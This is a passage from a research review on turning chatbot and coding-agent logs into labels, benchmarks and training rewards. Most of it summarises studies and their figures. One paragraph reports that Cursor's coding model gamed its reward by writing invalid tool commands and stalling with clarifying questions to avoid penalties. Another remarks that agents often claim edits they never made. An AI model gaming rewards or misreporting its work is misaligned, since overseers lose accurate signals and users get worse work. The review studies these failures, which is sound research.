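The additional labels improved performance on three datasets but reduced it on Stack Overflow, where the rules were worst and some kinds of request had very few examples. Adding randomly labelled requests reduced performance on all four datasets, so the gains didn't come just from having more data. Rules that labelled many requests were more useful than accurate rules that labelled few. On AskGit, the 20 most accurate rules combined did barely better than chance, probably because they left most requests unlabelled.

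The most complete test on a chat log is *Bootstrapping Conversational Agents With Weak Supervision* (2018), in which Mallinar, Shah and colleagues at IBM used 40,800 messages from customers to support staff. Sixteen employees each had eight minutes per topic to find messages about it, such as requests to schedule a call. Half used the full method, in which they typed searches and marked a few results from each as right or wrong. If more than 60% of the marks agreed, the system gave that label to all top 100 results. Each search thus became a labelling function. A label model combined these functions and also learned which searches overlapped.

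The resulting classifiers had an average precision of 0.19 and recall of 0.15. The other eight employees used the search tool only to find messages to label by hand, and their classifiers had a precision of 0.04 and a recall of 0.55. The full method reduced false alarms but missed most of the relevant messages. Its reported accuracy of 96% means little because each topic occurred in only about 2% of messages. The employees were beginners and were rushed, and some typed near-duplicate searches such as "meeting", "schedule meeting" and "schedule meeting time". Mallinar and colleagues think these narrow searches contributed to the low recall.

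### How far to trust the combined probability

*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not assume rules are independent. The method considers every set of true labels consistent with how often the rules err, abstain and disagree. For any group of items, it then reports the lowest and highest share that could have a given label.

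In the complaint example, suppose 14.8% of replies are flagged by both the keyword rule and the repeat rule. Each rule misses 20% of complaints, so both flag between 60% and 80% of complaints, which is 10.8% to 14.4% of all replies. Between 73% and 97% of the replies flagged by both rules are therefore complaints, however much the rules' misses overlap.

Álvarez and colleagues estimated the rules' error rates from 100 hand-labelled items. They compared their method's probabilities with those of older methods on eight datasets by measuring *calibration error*. This is roughly the gap between the predicted probability of a label and how often the label is correct. For Snorkel, the best-known label model, the error ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Their method had a lower error than Snorkel on six of the eight datasets, but its error was still 0.30 on one of them. Snorkel had no hand labels, so the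 comparison favours the new method.

Snorkel assigned fewer wrong labels than a majority vote on only one of the same datasets, tied on two and did worse on five. Together with the ORCAS-I result, this is a good reason to try a majority vote first.

The intervals are wide when there are few rules or few items in the group. Rare labels also make the rules' error rates harder to estimate, since a sample of 100 replies would contain only about 18 complaints.

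### Judging a response by how people reply

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used simple rules on real replies to a social chatbot. They had 3.1 million messages from users of Meta's BlenderBot, collected between August 2022 and January 2023. They tried several ways of labelling a response as good or bad:

- whether the user replied at all
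- whether the reply had at least 5 words, or at least 20
- whether an existing sentiment model rated the reply as positive, or at least not negative
- whether an existing emotion model rated it as joyful.

For the sentiment and emotion rules, the reply also had to be at least five words long. Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each rule instead of combining the rules with a label model. Each classifier took the conversation and the response as input, but not the reply. To produce a new response, they had BlenderBot write 20 candidates and used the classifier to pick the best one.

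Crowdworkers then compared the chosen responses with those of the ordinary chatbot. The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen responses won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 labeled whether responses were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Rule for a good response | Classifier accuracy | Win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly |
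|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replied | 0.68 | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | 0.62 | +5 | 19% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | 0.76 | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| Not negative | 0.60 | +8.5 | 13% | 6% |
| Positive | 0.67 | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joyful | 0.68 | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Long replies and joyful replies were the most useful signals, and the only ones whose win rates were significant at the 5% level. Part of the gain came from having 20 candidates to choose from, since choosing the one BlenderBot itself rated most probable gave a win rate of 3 points without any user data. Against that version, the 20-word rule won 37% of comparisons and lost 29.5%, while the joy rule won 33% and lost 29%.

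Rewarding the chatbot for getting any reply was the worst choice. It didn't improve the responses and made more of them controversial, possibly because provocative remarks draw replies. The 20-word rule produced more unfriendly responses, perhaps for the same reason. Controversial responses rose from 34 to 49 and unfriendly ones from 18 to 25, but with only about 200 responses per version, some of these increases could be due to chance. The drop from 34 controversial responses to 17 with the joy rule is more convincing, though Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy could mean avoiding serious subjects such as injustice. Every rule also made the chatbot ask for information more often, which users may not always want.

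The classifier accuracies measure only how well a classifier could predict the user's reply from the response, with 0.50 as chance. Nobody checked by hand how often a long or joyful reply followed a good response. Pang and colleagues dropped rules that their classifiers couldn't predict well, including one for angry or disgusted replies, where accuracy was only about 0.55. That made sense for choosing responses before the user replies, but someone mining a log already has the angry reply and doesn't need to predict it.

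These rules may also not work for other kinds of conversation. The crowdworkers were told to prefer responses that were sensible, engaging and friendly, which suits small talk. When people ask a chatbot for code, a long reply from the user may well be a detailed bug report, and no reply may mean that the code worked.

### The closest studies on user feedback

*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) comes closest to applying the full method to feedback. The researchers wrote simple rules, called labelling functions, to mark users' satisfaction turn by turn in conversations with Amazon's Alexa. For privacy reasons, they couldn't send customers' conversations to outside annotators, so they trained on labels made by these rules and kept the hand labels for testing. One rule gave the last turn of a conversation the user's own rating. People talking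 to Alexa don't write code or paste in long documents, so the rules would need testing again on a log such as WildChat.

Other studies use parts of the method:

- *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (2022) concerns a voice assistant. Its researchers had experts label a few turns and trained a simple statistical model on them, using clues such as negative words in the user's next utterance. That model then labelled the remaining turns. The experts' labels determined how much each clue counted, so the researchers didn't have to infer this from agreement between rules.
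- *HERALD* (2021) uses text patterns and dialogue acts to find bored or disengaged users in social chats. It then estimates how much each training example helps the classifier, and reverses the labels of those that do harm.
- *Customer Sentiment Analysis using Weak Supervision for Customer-Agent Chat* (2021) combines five labelling functions with Snorkel and trains a language model on the result. But it looks for customers' mood, and a customer who is angry about a late parcel may have no complaint about the last answer.

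Rules that use only the response, not the user's reply, can also fail to recognize a correct answer. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) used simple rules to decide which of two responses was better. When the prompt was to find the year Nebraska joined the union, one response was "1867" and the other was "What year?" The combined rules ranked the second higher because none of them checked facts. A user's reply can provide that check when the user knows the answer or has run the code.

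The clearest comparison on feedback itself still comes from the 2019 self-feeding chatbot, where a classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples found about three times as many dissatisfied messages as a list of phrases did. That result and the email study both suggest starting with several hundred hand-labelled replies and using rules to add to them. Rules are most attractive for rare replies with predictable wording, such as thanks, because a keyword search can cover a million turns with almost no effort and give annotators a sample containing many more of those replies. A language model with written instructions can supply another vote, but it should get only one vote however many times the researcher rewords the question.

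## How does a conversation become a task that can be scored?

To turn a logged conversation into a test for other models, researchers usually have to rewrite the request, restore the files it refers to, and decide what counts as a correct result. Most conversations never become tasks. The largest project of this kind produced 281 tasks from 110,170 sessions. Researchers who skip the rewriting and restoring can keep almost every request, but they depend on language models to judge the results, and the standard for a good enough result varies between models.

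Most of the 2026 work uses sessions with agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code.

### What a raw request lacks

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, "the export is broken again, fix it". After the first attempt they add, "keep the old file format", and after the second, "it crashes on empty lists". They accept the third version. Another agent can't attempt the opening request without the programmer's files as they were that day. It also wouldn't know to keep the old file format, which the programmer mentioned only after seeing a problem with the first attempt. The log also has no answer key, because the version the programmer accepted may still have faults.

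In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 242 tasks from public coding sessions and 56 from a company's internal ones, and traced each requirement to the messages behind it. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement depended on a message after the first.

They also had a language model write task descriptions from different amounts of the log, and compared these with a list of everything the user had wanted. For work that took several sessions, descriptions written from the opening message fully covered only 26% of the requirements on average, compared with 54% for the first session and 75% for the complete log. For work that took one session, coverage rose from 49% with the opening message to 78% with the whole session. An agent tested on the opening message alone would often fail because it hadn't guessed the remaining requirements.

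Ready-made tests are also often missing. In 57.9% of the public tasks, the code the programmer finally accepted included no changes to test files.

### Early benchmarks from chat logs

Two projects from 2024 established the approach for ordinary chat. According to *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), WildBench took 1,024 challenging tasks from over a million chat logs and scored responses against a checklist specific to each task instead of an answer key. The BenchBuilder pipeline then automated the selection by searching Chatbot Arena and WildChat for hard, open-ended prompts. The resulting set, Arena-Hard, was tested on how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

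Both projects avoided most of the repair work because they grade a single written response and have no files to restore. They also deliberately chose difficult requests. That makes a benchmark better at ranking models, but a model's score on it is a poor measure of how often the model satisfies ordinary users.

### Rebuilding a coding task

SessionFarmer, Lu and colleagues' system, is the most complete published example of the repairs. For the public tasks, they used SWE-chat, the collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents.

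The first step is to find where a task begins and ends. Whenever a programmer commits code (saves a version of it), the recording tool logs which conversations were open. SessionFarmer groups commits that are less than a day apart and share a conversation. Because some of the open conversations have nothing to do with the code, a language model then reads each one alongside the code changes and must cite messages or edits that led to those changes. A conversation counts only if all three votes are positive. The model then divides each group into episodes, each with a single goal, and an episode is kept only if two separate runs choose the same start and end.

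Restoring the files is fairly easy, because the version history contains the code from before the episode. But programmers also rely on tools installed on their own machines, which the project's files don't list. A language model looks for these tools in the transcripts, and an ordinary program discards any it lists that the transcripts don't mention. An agent then builds a self-contained copy of the setup that has to work offline.

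Next, an agent writes the task statement as a list of requirements that were still in force at the end of the episode, citing the messages that support each one. Requirements can come from the user's instructions or from the original agent's proposals that the user approved. The writing agent may use the finished code only to check which requirements the user and original agent completed, which helps keep the solution out of the statement. The user's rejections also become requirements, such as "Keep the old file format", while the statement omits requests that the user later withdrew. The agent under test sees neither the rejected attempt nor the complaint.

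Finally, another agent writes the tests. The finished code has to pass them in three fresh runs, and the starting code has to fail. The tests must also reject several *mutants*, each a copy of the finished code with one requirement deliberately broken. In one task, a server with no list of allowed addresses should admit everyone, but a server with a list of address ranges should block addresses outside those ranges. One mutant admitted everyone if the list contained ranges but no single addresses. The first tests missed this because they used only lists that had both. Across all tasks, the first usable tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants, and the test writer had to improve them without seeing the mutants' code.

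As a last check, an agent attempts the task using only the task statement. If the tests reject an attempt that the test writer considers correct, or accept one it considers wrong, the test writer revises the tests.

| Stage | Number left | Main reasons for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in SWE-chat | 5,851 | |
| Sessions that pass automatic checks | 3,805 | Unsuitable licence, unsupported format |
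| Groups of commits | 2,708 | |
| Groups with a relevant conversation | 1,367 | No conversation contributed to the code |
| Episodes | 356 | No suitable goal, or the two runs disagreed |
| Episodes of a suitable size and type | 338 | Too many sessions |
| Episodes with a working setup | 337 | |
| Episodes with an acceptable statement and solution | 275 | Faulty statement (27), poor-quality solution (34) |
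| Finished tasks | 242 | Solution contradicts the statement (18), no valid tests (12) |

The known solution needs checking too. Late in the process, SessionFarmer removed 34 episodes because code that had gone into the real project failed the quality standard it applies to every solution, and another 18 because the code conflicted with the statement. Removing these cases makes the tasks more reliable. It probably also biases the collection towards work that went well, since a session in which the user gave up has no finished solution to check against.

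The process took about 1.8 hours of computer time and 18 million input tokens (word pieces) per finished task. Lu and colleagues compare this with FrontierCode, a benchmark written by programmers, which took them more than 40 hours per task.

### How often the tests are wrong

To find out whether the final checks helped, Lu and colleagues took 30 tasks in which the last round of revision had changed the tests. They had GPT-6 Astra judge whether solutions by two other models were correct, and compared its verdicts with the test results.

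| | GPT-5.6 Terra, before revision | After | GPT-5.5, before revision | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that the tests rejected | 68% | 34% | 81% | 49% |
| Incorrect solutions that the tests accepted | 8% | 24% | 13% | 30% |

The revision helped overall, but the revised tests still rejected between a third and a half of the correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra judged 57% of Terra's attempts and 54% of GPT-5.5's to be correct, while the tests passed 48% and 41%. The best result on the full set of public tasks, 39.3% for Kimi K3, may therefore be too low. The error rates could be lower on the other 212 tasks, since the first tests for these 30 had needed fixing. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts could also be wrong.

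Four engineers who had written the company's code reviewed 28 of the 56 internal tasks, with two reviewers for each. They accepted the episode boundaries in 94.6% of reviews and the task statement in all 52 reviews that got that far. This is strong evidence that the statements describe real work, but the engineers didn't review the tests, which are the weaker part of the process.

### Complaints as checklist items

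A user's complaint can also help score responses. Shi and colleagues searched WildChat for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, such as concise and direct answers. They used the summaries to build preference pairs, and also gave them to GPT-4o as checklists when it compared two responses to a user's request.

GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 57.14% of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (63.27%). But the annotators disagreed with each other on more than a third of the comparisons. The percentages match 28 and 31 out of 49. If the sample was that small, the two rates differ by only three comparisons.

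In another test with 500 pairs, GPT-4o was more likely to choose the response written to suit the user when it had the checklists. With them, it chose that response over 70% of the time when GPT-4o had also written it. The test is partly circular, because the response and the checklist came from the same summary.

Checklists built from complaints can also be unfair, because a reply such as "make it vegan" may add a requirement that nobody could have known from the original request. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses later complaints to find requirements the user had but didn't state, and keeps only those a competent researcher could have inferred at the time. It excludes personal preferences and anything the user first thought of later.

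ARE-bench contains 75 tasks from the projects of recruited researchers. Each task starts in the middle of a session. The agent receives the user's request at that point, a summary of earlier requests still in effect (about ten on average), and the project's files. The builders recreate these files by replaying every recorded change up to that moment and leave in the failed attempts and outdated versions. The score comes from a hidden checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items.

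In one task, a researcher asked an agent to repair a stalled training run for a model that matches photographs to 3D scenes. Two attempts both got the training going again. One passed all 20 items, while the other passed 16 because it had changed parts of the method the researcher was trying to reproduce.

Three of the seven models tested succeeded in about 69% of runs when the checklist covered only the current request and general professional standards. Their success rates fell to between 28% and 40% when it also covered earlier decisions and the project's own materials. Adding items discovered through users' later demands for rework had much less effect, turning only one or two of each model's 225 runs from success to failure, perhaps because there were few such items or because runs that failed them had already failed others.

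A language model also scores the checklists. Before releasing a task, the builders give this judge an empty result and a convincing fake, both of which should score badly. The task's author then reads every item that a trial run failed. On 9,874 items, two other judge models agreed 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72, and they ranked the agents in nearly the same order. But an agent succeeds only if it passes every item. If the disagreements were spread evenly, two judges would agree on every item of a 16-item checklist only about 30% of the time. The success rates, including the top score of 66.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, could therefore shift with a different judge. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the judges with independent human labels.

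### Replaying the user's objections

Putting every requirement into one statement makes a task easier to score, but it removes the exchange between user and agent. Researchers can't restore that exchange by replaying the user's old messages to a new agent, because those messages may respond to things only the original agent did. For example, "Keep the old file format" makes no sense if the new agent never changed the format.

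*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a language model to play the user. After each turn by the agent, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, such as a correction or a new requirement. It has a list of what the original user wanted and the circumstances in which they spoke up, so it should object only when the new agent gives it reason to. The researchers built 109 tasks from 11,260 sessions. They report whether each agent finished the task and how much correction it needed, and find that stronger agents generally need less correction.

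A language model writes a weighted list of goals once for each task, before seeing any attempt, and a judge with access to the code and test results decides which goals the agent met. Fixed tests alone can miss requirements that the user added during the conversation, and can reject a valid solution because it differs from the original one. A separate measure tracks whether the simulated user passed on the real user's requests, since an agent can't satisfy a requirement it was never given.

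*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested a similar simulator directly on users' rejections. It replayed recorded sessions with agents instructed either to avoid or to repeat the actions that the original user had objected to. The agent that avoided them did better 66.3% of the time. This is clearly above chance, but a replay that faithfully reproduced the user's objections should favour that agent far more often. Sixteen users also replayed their own sessions with several agents, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents as a result.

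### Programs or judges

The most reliable scorer is usually a *verifier*, a program that checks a result and scores it the same way every time. But many requests don't produce a result that a program can check.

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) required a verifier for every task. The researchers started with 110,170 sessions in which an organisation's employees used OpenClaw, a popular agent. Of these, 76,155 involved tools, and 40,713 remained after the researchers removed automated messages. Filters for quality, privacy and duplicates left 6,995, of which 5,260 had a result that a program could check. The researchers built 414 candidate tasks from these and kept 281 after review. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models they tested, solved 65.8%.

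The filters removed only a quarter of the 6,995 good sessions explicitly for lack of a checkable result, so the low survival rate mostly has other causes. The filters also discard users' reactions. They treat repeated attempts at the same task as duplicates, although a user who repeats a request is often dissatisfied with the response.

To see whether the filtering had changed the mix of requests, Lv and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

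JSD = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*),

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Identical mixes score 0 and mixes with nothing in common score 1. Between the final tasks and the 76,155 sessions with tools, the divergence was 0.029 for the type of task and below 0.05 for three other measures, such as the number of user messages.

These figures are small but not quite negligible. With two types of task, a change from an even split to 70–30 gives a divergence of 0.030. Requiring a verifier caused hardly any of the change, with a divergence of 0.0001 for the type of task. The largest shift came when the researchers chose candidates and deliberately included more of the rare types.

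The bigger effect is probably within each type of request. Lv and colleagues removed requests requiring subjective or aesthetic judgement. One task that remained was to write an educational animation. Its verifier checks that the files are in the right place, the code is valid and the required scenes exist, but not whether the animation is any good. The benchmark still includes this type of request, but its definition of success is narrower than the user's.

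SessionFarmer's counts show more directly that the mix of programming languages changed. Between the 356 episodes and the 242 finished tasks, TypeScript cases fell by 28%, while cases in languages outside the five most common fell by 53%, from 43 to 20.

Lv and colleagues had people label the outcomes of 281 runs and used the labels to test a language model as an auditor. The model agreed with the human labels 81.5% of the time when it could see the agent's actions and the verifier's checks, and 31.7% of the time when it saw only the agent's final answer. This is a good argument for letting judges inspect the work, since agents often claim to have made changes that they haven't. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the verifiers themselves were wrong.

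K-Bench instead uses each user's first message and attached files exactly as sent. Brueckner and colleagues at K-Dense, a company that runs an agent for scientists, drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000. They dropped only the 22 requests that at least one of nine models refused, which left 178. Three language models then opened the files each agent had produced and scored the work from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept it with minor edits.

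The judges ranked the nine models almost identically, but the strictest rated 22% of the runs fully successful and the most lenient 49%. First place is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, which came top overall, was also one of the judges, and the other two ranked Claude Opus 5 higher. No person scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge would agree most closely with a scientist. Brueckner and colleagues also discarded every follow-up turn, which might have contained some of the original users' verdicts.

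| Benchmark | Starting material | Tasks | Who or what scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 110,170 sessions | 281 | A verifier for each task |
| SWE-Together | 11,260 sessions | 109 | A model judge with fixed goals and test results |
| SessionFarmer's public tasks | 5,851 sessions | 242 | Tests, plus a model judge for code quality |
| ARE-bench | Sessions from recruited researchers | 75 | A model judge with a checklist |
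| K-Bench | 200 sessions | 178 | Three model judges |

The share of conversations that become tasks depends on the researchers' standards as well as on the log. Lu and colleagues drew 242 tasks from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, while SWE-Together includes only 48 from the same sessions. A team that wants to rank models on work with clear results should use verifiers and check them against human labels. K-Bench's approach suits a team that wants to know how its own users' requests turn out, provided experts score a sample to set the standard.

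### Issues paired with accepted fixes

Conversations between people can also supply tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, pairs problem reports that programmers posted on GitHub with the code changes that fixed them. The report becomes the request and the project's own tests score the answer, which makes much of the repair work unnecessary.

These tests still misjudge solutions. The original set had 2,294 tasks, and 90 engineers screened tasks from it to help produce a smaller set of 500. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on the smaller set too, because many of the remaining tests rejected correct solutions or required unspecified behaviour.

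People also write differently to each other than to an agent. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared GitHub reports with requests that programmers at Meta typed to a coding assistant. The reports mostly describe symptoms and include the context needed to understand them, while the requests give instructions and assume knowledge of the company's internal tools.

REAP combines the two kinds of source by pairing the programmer's exact words with the code change that colleagues later approved. It avoids late requirements by using only conversations with a single request, so it has no follow-up turns to learn from. Tens of thousands of code changes yielded 132 tasks. A language model first removes requests that tests can't score, such as those for explanations or changes to a page's appearance. In a check of 100 requests, the model's verdict matched the joint verdict of two human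 annotators 87% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 85% of the time. Most of the model's errors were rejections of usable requests.

Restoring the files is harder at Meta than in a small public project because the company's search tools and build systems work only with recent code. The pipeline therefore removes the accepted change from the current code and asks the agent to make it again. As the code evolves, old changes become impossible to remove cleanly, so the team has to keep rebuilding the benchmark.

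### Consent and personal data

Privacy and licensing rules exclude some requests before anyone considers how to score them. Lu and colleagues dropped 964 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions because the project's licence wasn't on their list of permissive licences. They also removed personal details from the public tasks and won't release the company's tasks.

Lv and colleagues used only employees' sessions, with the organisation's authorisation, and replaced names, passwords and internal addresses. They rejected any request whose meaning this would have changed. Tasks that depended on private services or files were also more likely to drop out, so the published benchmark contains less work tied to a company's own systems. Lin and colleagues warn that removing details from a task may also take away clues an agent needs to understand the project.

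K-Bench avoided this loss because it left users' requests and attachments unedited. It relied on the platform's terms of service rather than asking users individually, and sent the material to nine outside model providers under settings meant to prevent them from keeping it. The tasks can't be published, so no outside group can run a new model on them.

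## How does a reply become a reward or a training update?

Researchers have tried four main ways of training a model on users' replies. One is to label each reply as positive or negative and reinforce the response accordingly. Another is to rewrite the criticised response and train on both versions. A third is to train a reward model to predict users' reactions. The fourth uses no labels and compares the model's word choices with and without the reply in its input. All four have improved models in published tests, but the largest gain with live users comes from a picture-guessing game, and results on chat logs depend heavily on filtering and on which model writes the new responses.

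### Reinforcing what users accept

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own games with people. A player and the model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The player describes three to five target shapes in ordinary language, usually over several messages, and the model selects or deselects shapes in response. They win if the model has exactly the targets selected within 20 turns. The descriptions are often ambiguous because a shape that looks like a bat to one person may look like a lowercase "w" to another.

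After each round of about 330 games, the researchers did the following:

1. They had the model read each past move together with the messages that followed, and label the player's feedback as positive or negative. Another version also allowed "neutral". The instructions list words such as "no" and "undo" as signs of negative feedback, and treat moving on to the next stage as positive.
2. They converted the labels to rewards: 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative.
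3. They retrained the model on the games from all rounds so far and put it back into play.

Versions of IDEFICS2-8B, a small open model that can process images, selected the shapes and labelled the feedback, so no stronger model supplied the judgements.

Chen and colleagues compared three training objectives. The simplest, filtered fine-tuning, trains the model to repeat the moves labelled positive and discards the rest. Another is a basic form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model in the direction

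*c* × *R* × ∇ log *P*(*a* | *x*),

where *a* is the move, *x* is the game so far, *R* is the reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For positive moves, *c* is 1. For negative ones, it is the move's current probability divided by its probability when the model made it. If that probability has dropped from 0.20 to 0.02, the penalty shrinks to a tenth. Without this factor, moves that are already very unlikely could dominate the training, because log *P* falls without limit as *P* approaches zero. The last objective, KTO, also learns from separate good and bad examples.

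Filtered fine-tuning worked best. Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. The share of moves that exactly matched a human's choice rose from 31% to 53%. Players could have become better at instructing the model, so the researchers brought back the original version in the last round. It won only 33% of its games, which is strong evidence that the model itself had improved.

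The objectives that also used negative feedback did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a penalty rules out one move among many without indicating a better one. They also report that the labeller's precision for positive feedback was above 90%, but they count neutral turns labelled positive as correct. Such mistakes did little harm in this game, and the version without a neutral category did better because it had more examples to train on.

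The method would be harder to use on a chat log. A player who moves on to the next shape has probably accepted the last selection, but a chatbot user who makes a new request may have liked or disliked the previous response. Explicit praise occurs in only about 1% of WildChat's follow-up turns, and some of that is for breaking the chatbot's rules. Chen and colleagues also warn that their model became specialised in the game and probably got worse at other things.

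A commercial version already runs on a much larger scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality.

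Training also taught Cursor's model to avoid penalties. The company had been discarding responses that contained an invalid tool command, so the model began to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. A chatbot trained only on users' replies could develop a similar habit, because a response that makes the user leave never receives a complaint.

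### Rewriting the criticised response

A complaint often contains enough information to write a better response. Shi and colleagues used the complaints they found in WildChat to build preference pairs:

1. They took the conversation up to the criticised response as the prompt.
2. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted.
3. GPT-4o answered the prompt again with this summary in its instructions, along with an instruction to keep the response safe.
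4. The new response became the preferred one and the criticised response became the rejected one.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the model to be trained wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without. Smaller models followed the summaries less reliably, and GPT-4o, using the summaries as checklists, preferred the intended response only about half the time. Shi and colleagues discarded the other pairs, leaving 11,509 for Qwen 2, 10,659 for LLaMA 3 and 9,194 for Phi 3.

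They trained each model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y*⁺ and rejected response *y*⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β controls how strongly the pairs count, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a response's change in log-probability, times β, as its score. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the preferred response is better. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of *y*⁺ by 5 and lowers that of *y*⁻ by 5, the chance rises to σ(1), or 73%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

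For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of prompts without user feedback. GPT-4o chose the best of several responses to each prompt. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges each response against one from a reference model. The rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long responses.

| | Before training | GPT-4o's responses, WildChat complaints | GPT-4o's responses, UltraFeedback | Own responses, WildChat complaints | Own responses, UltraFeedback |
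|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

The pairs built from complaints gave better results than UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Shi and colleagues say that their data consistently outperformed UltraFeedback, but it did not for Qwen 2 with GPT-4o's responses. Most of each gain over the untrained model also appeared with UltraFeedback, so that part didn't depend on users' complaints.

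### Adding user profiles and filters

Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its own responses. They first replaced ChatGPT's responses in WildChat with Llama's, to avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models. For each follow-up labelled as a re-attempt with feedback, Llama then rewrote its response using the user's message. But the user was reacting to ChatGPT's response, so the complaint may not fit Llama's.

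Jin and colleagues also used Llama to summarise each user's past messages as a profile of up to five preferences. They added this profile to the prompt during DPO, so π(*y* | *x*) in the loss becomes π(*y* | *x*, *p*), where *p* is the profile. Someone who always wants brief answers can then influence the responses for users with similar profiles without making the model brief with everyone.

They filtered the pairs with Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model. They dropped any rewrite that scored lower than the original, given the user's profile. They also dropped pairs with a large gap between the two scores, and pairs where the original was short or scored very badly, which often indicates an unclear request.

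Most of the improvement came from filtering. Without it, training raised results by 2.5 points on a test based on WildChat users and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. With it, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points. Their main results imply gains of 22.4 and 22.1 instead, but the conclusion is the same. Filtering also means the method isn't independent of paid annotation, since reward models like Athene usually learn from annotated preferences.

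The next table compares this method with several alternatives. In the WildChat test, OpenAI's o3 simulated the user and compared each response with ChatGPT's original. The figures are for models without a profile in the prompt at test time.

| Training | WildChat test | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New responses written without the user's reply | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
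| Rewrites based on the user's reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Athene's scores, without user profiles | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Athene's scores, with user profiles | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Using the reply added 5.7 points on the WildChat test but only about one point on the other two. Researchers still dispute how much the content of feedback helps. The last two rows show a method that needs no reply. Llama wrote many responses to each request, Athene scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. This method did far better on the standard benchmarks. Adding profiles to Athene's prompt helped mainly with personalisation, where the win rate rose from 52.7% to 61.0%.

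Ten people also compared responses, 50 conversation turns each, and preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also tested the rewriting method on reasoning, without profiles. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to math problems from a dataset in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first wrong step, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without explaining the mistake. Llama revised the solutions and trained on the resulting pairs.

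| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (mathematics) | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| Average | 26.5% | 31.8% |

The gains on science questions are encouraging because the training data contained only mathematics. However, human annotators had located the errors, and few chatbot users could identify the first wrong step as reliably. The result is therefore better evidence that accurate feedback helps than that feedback in chat logs does. Jin and colleagues also didn't test rewriting without the feedback in this experiment, so some of the gain may come from giving the model a second attempt.

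### Predicting the user's reaction

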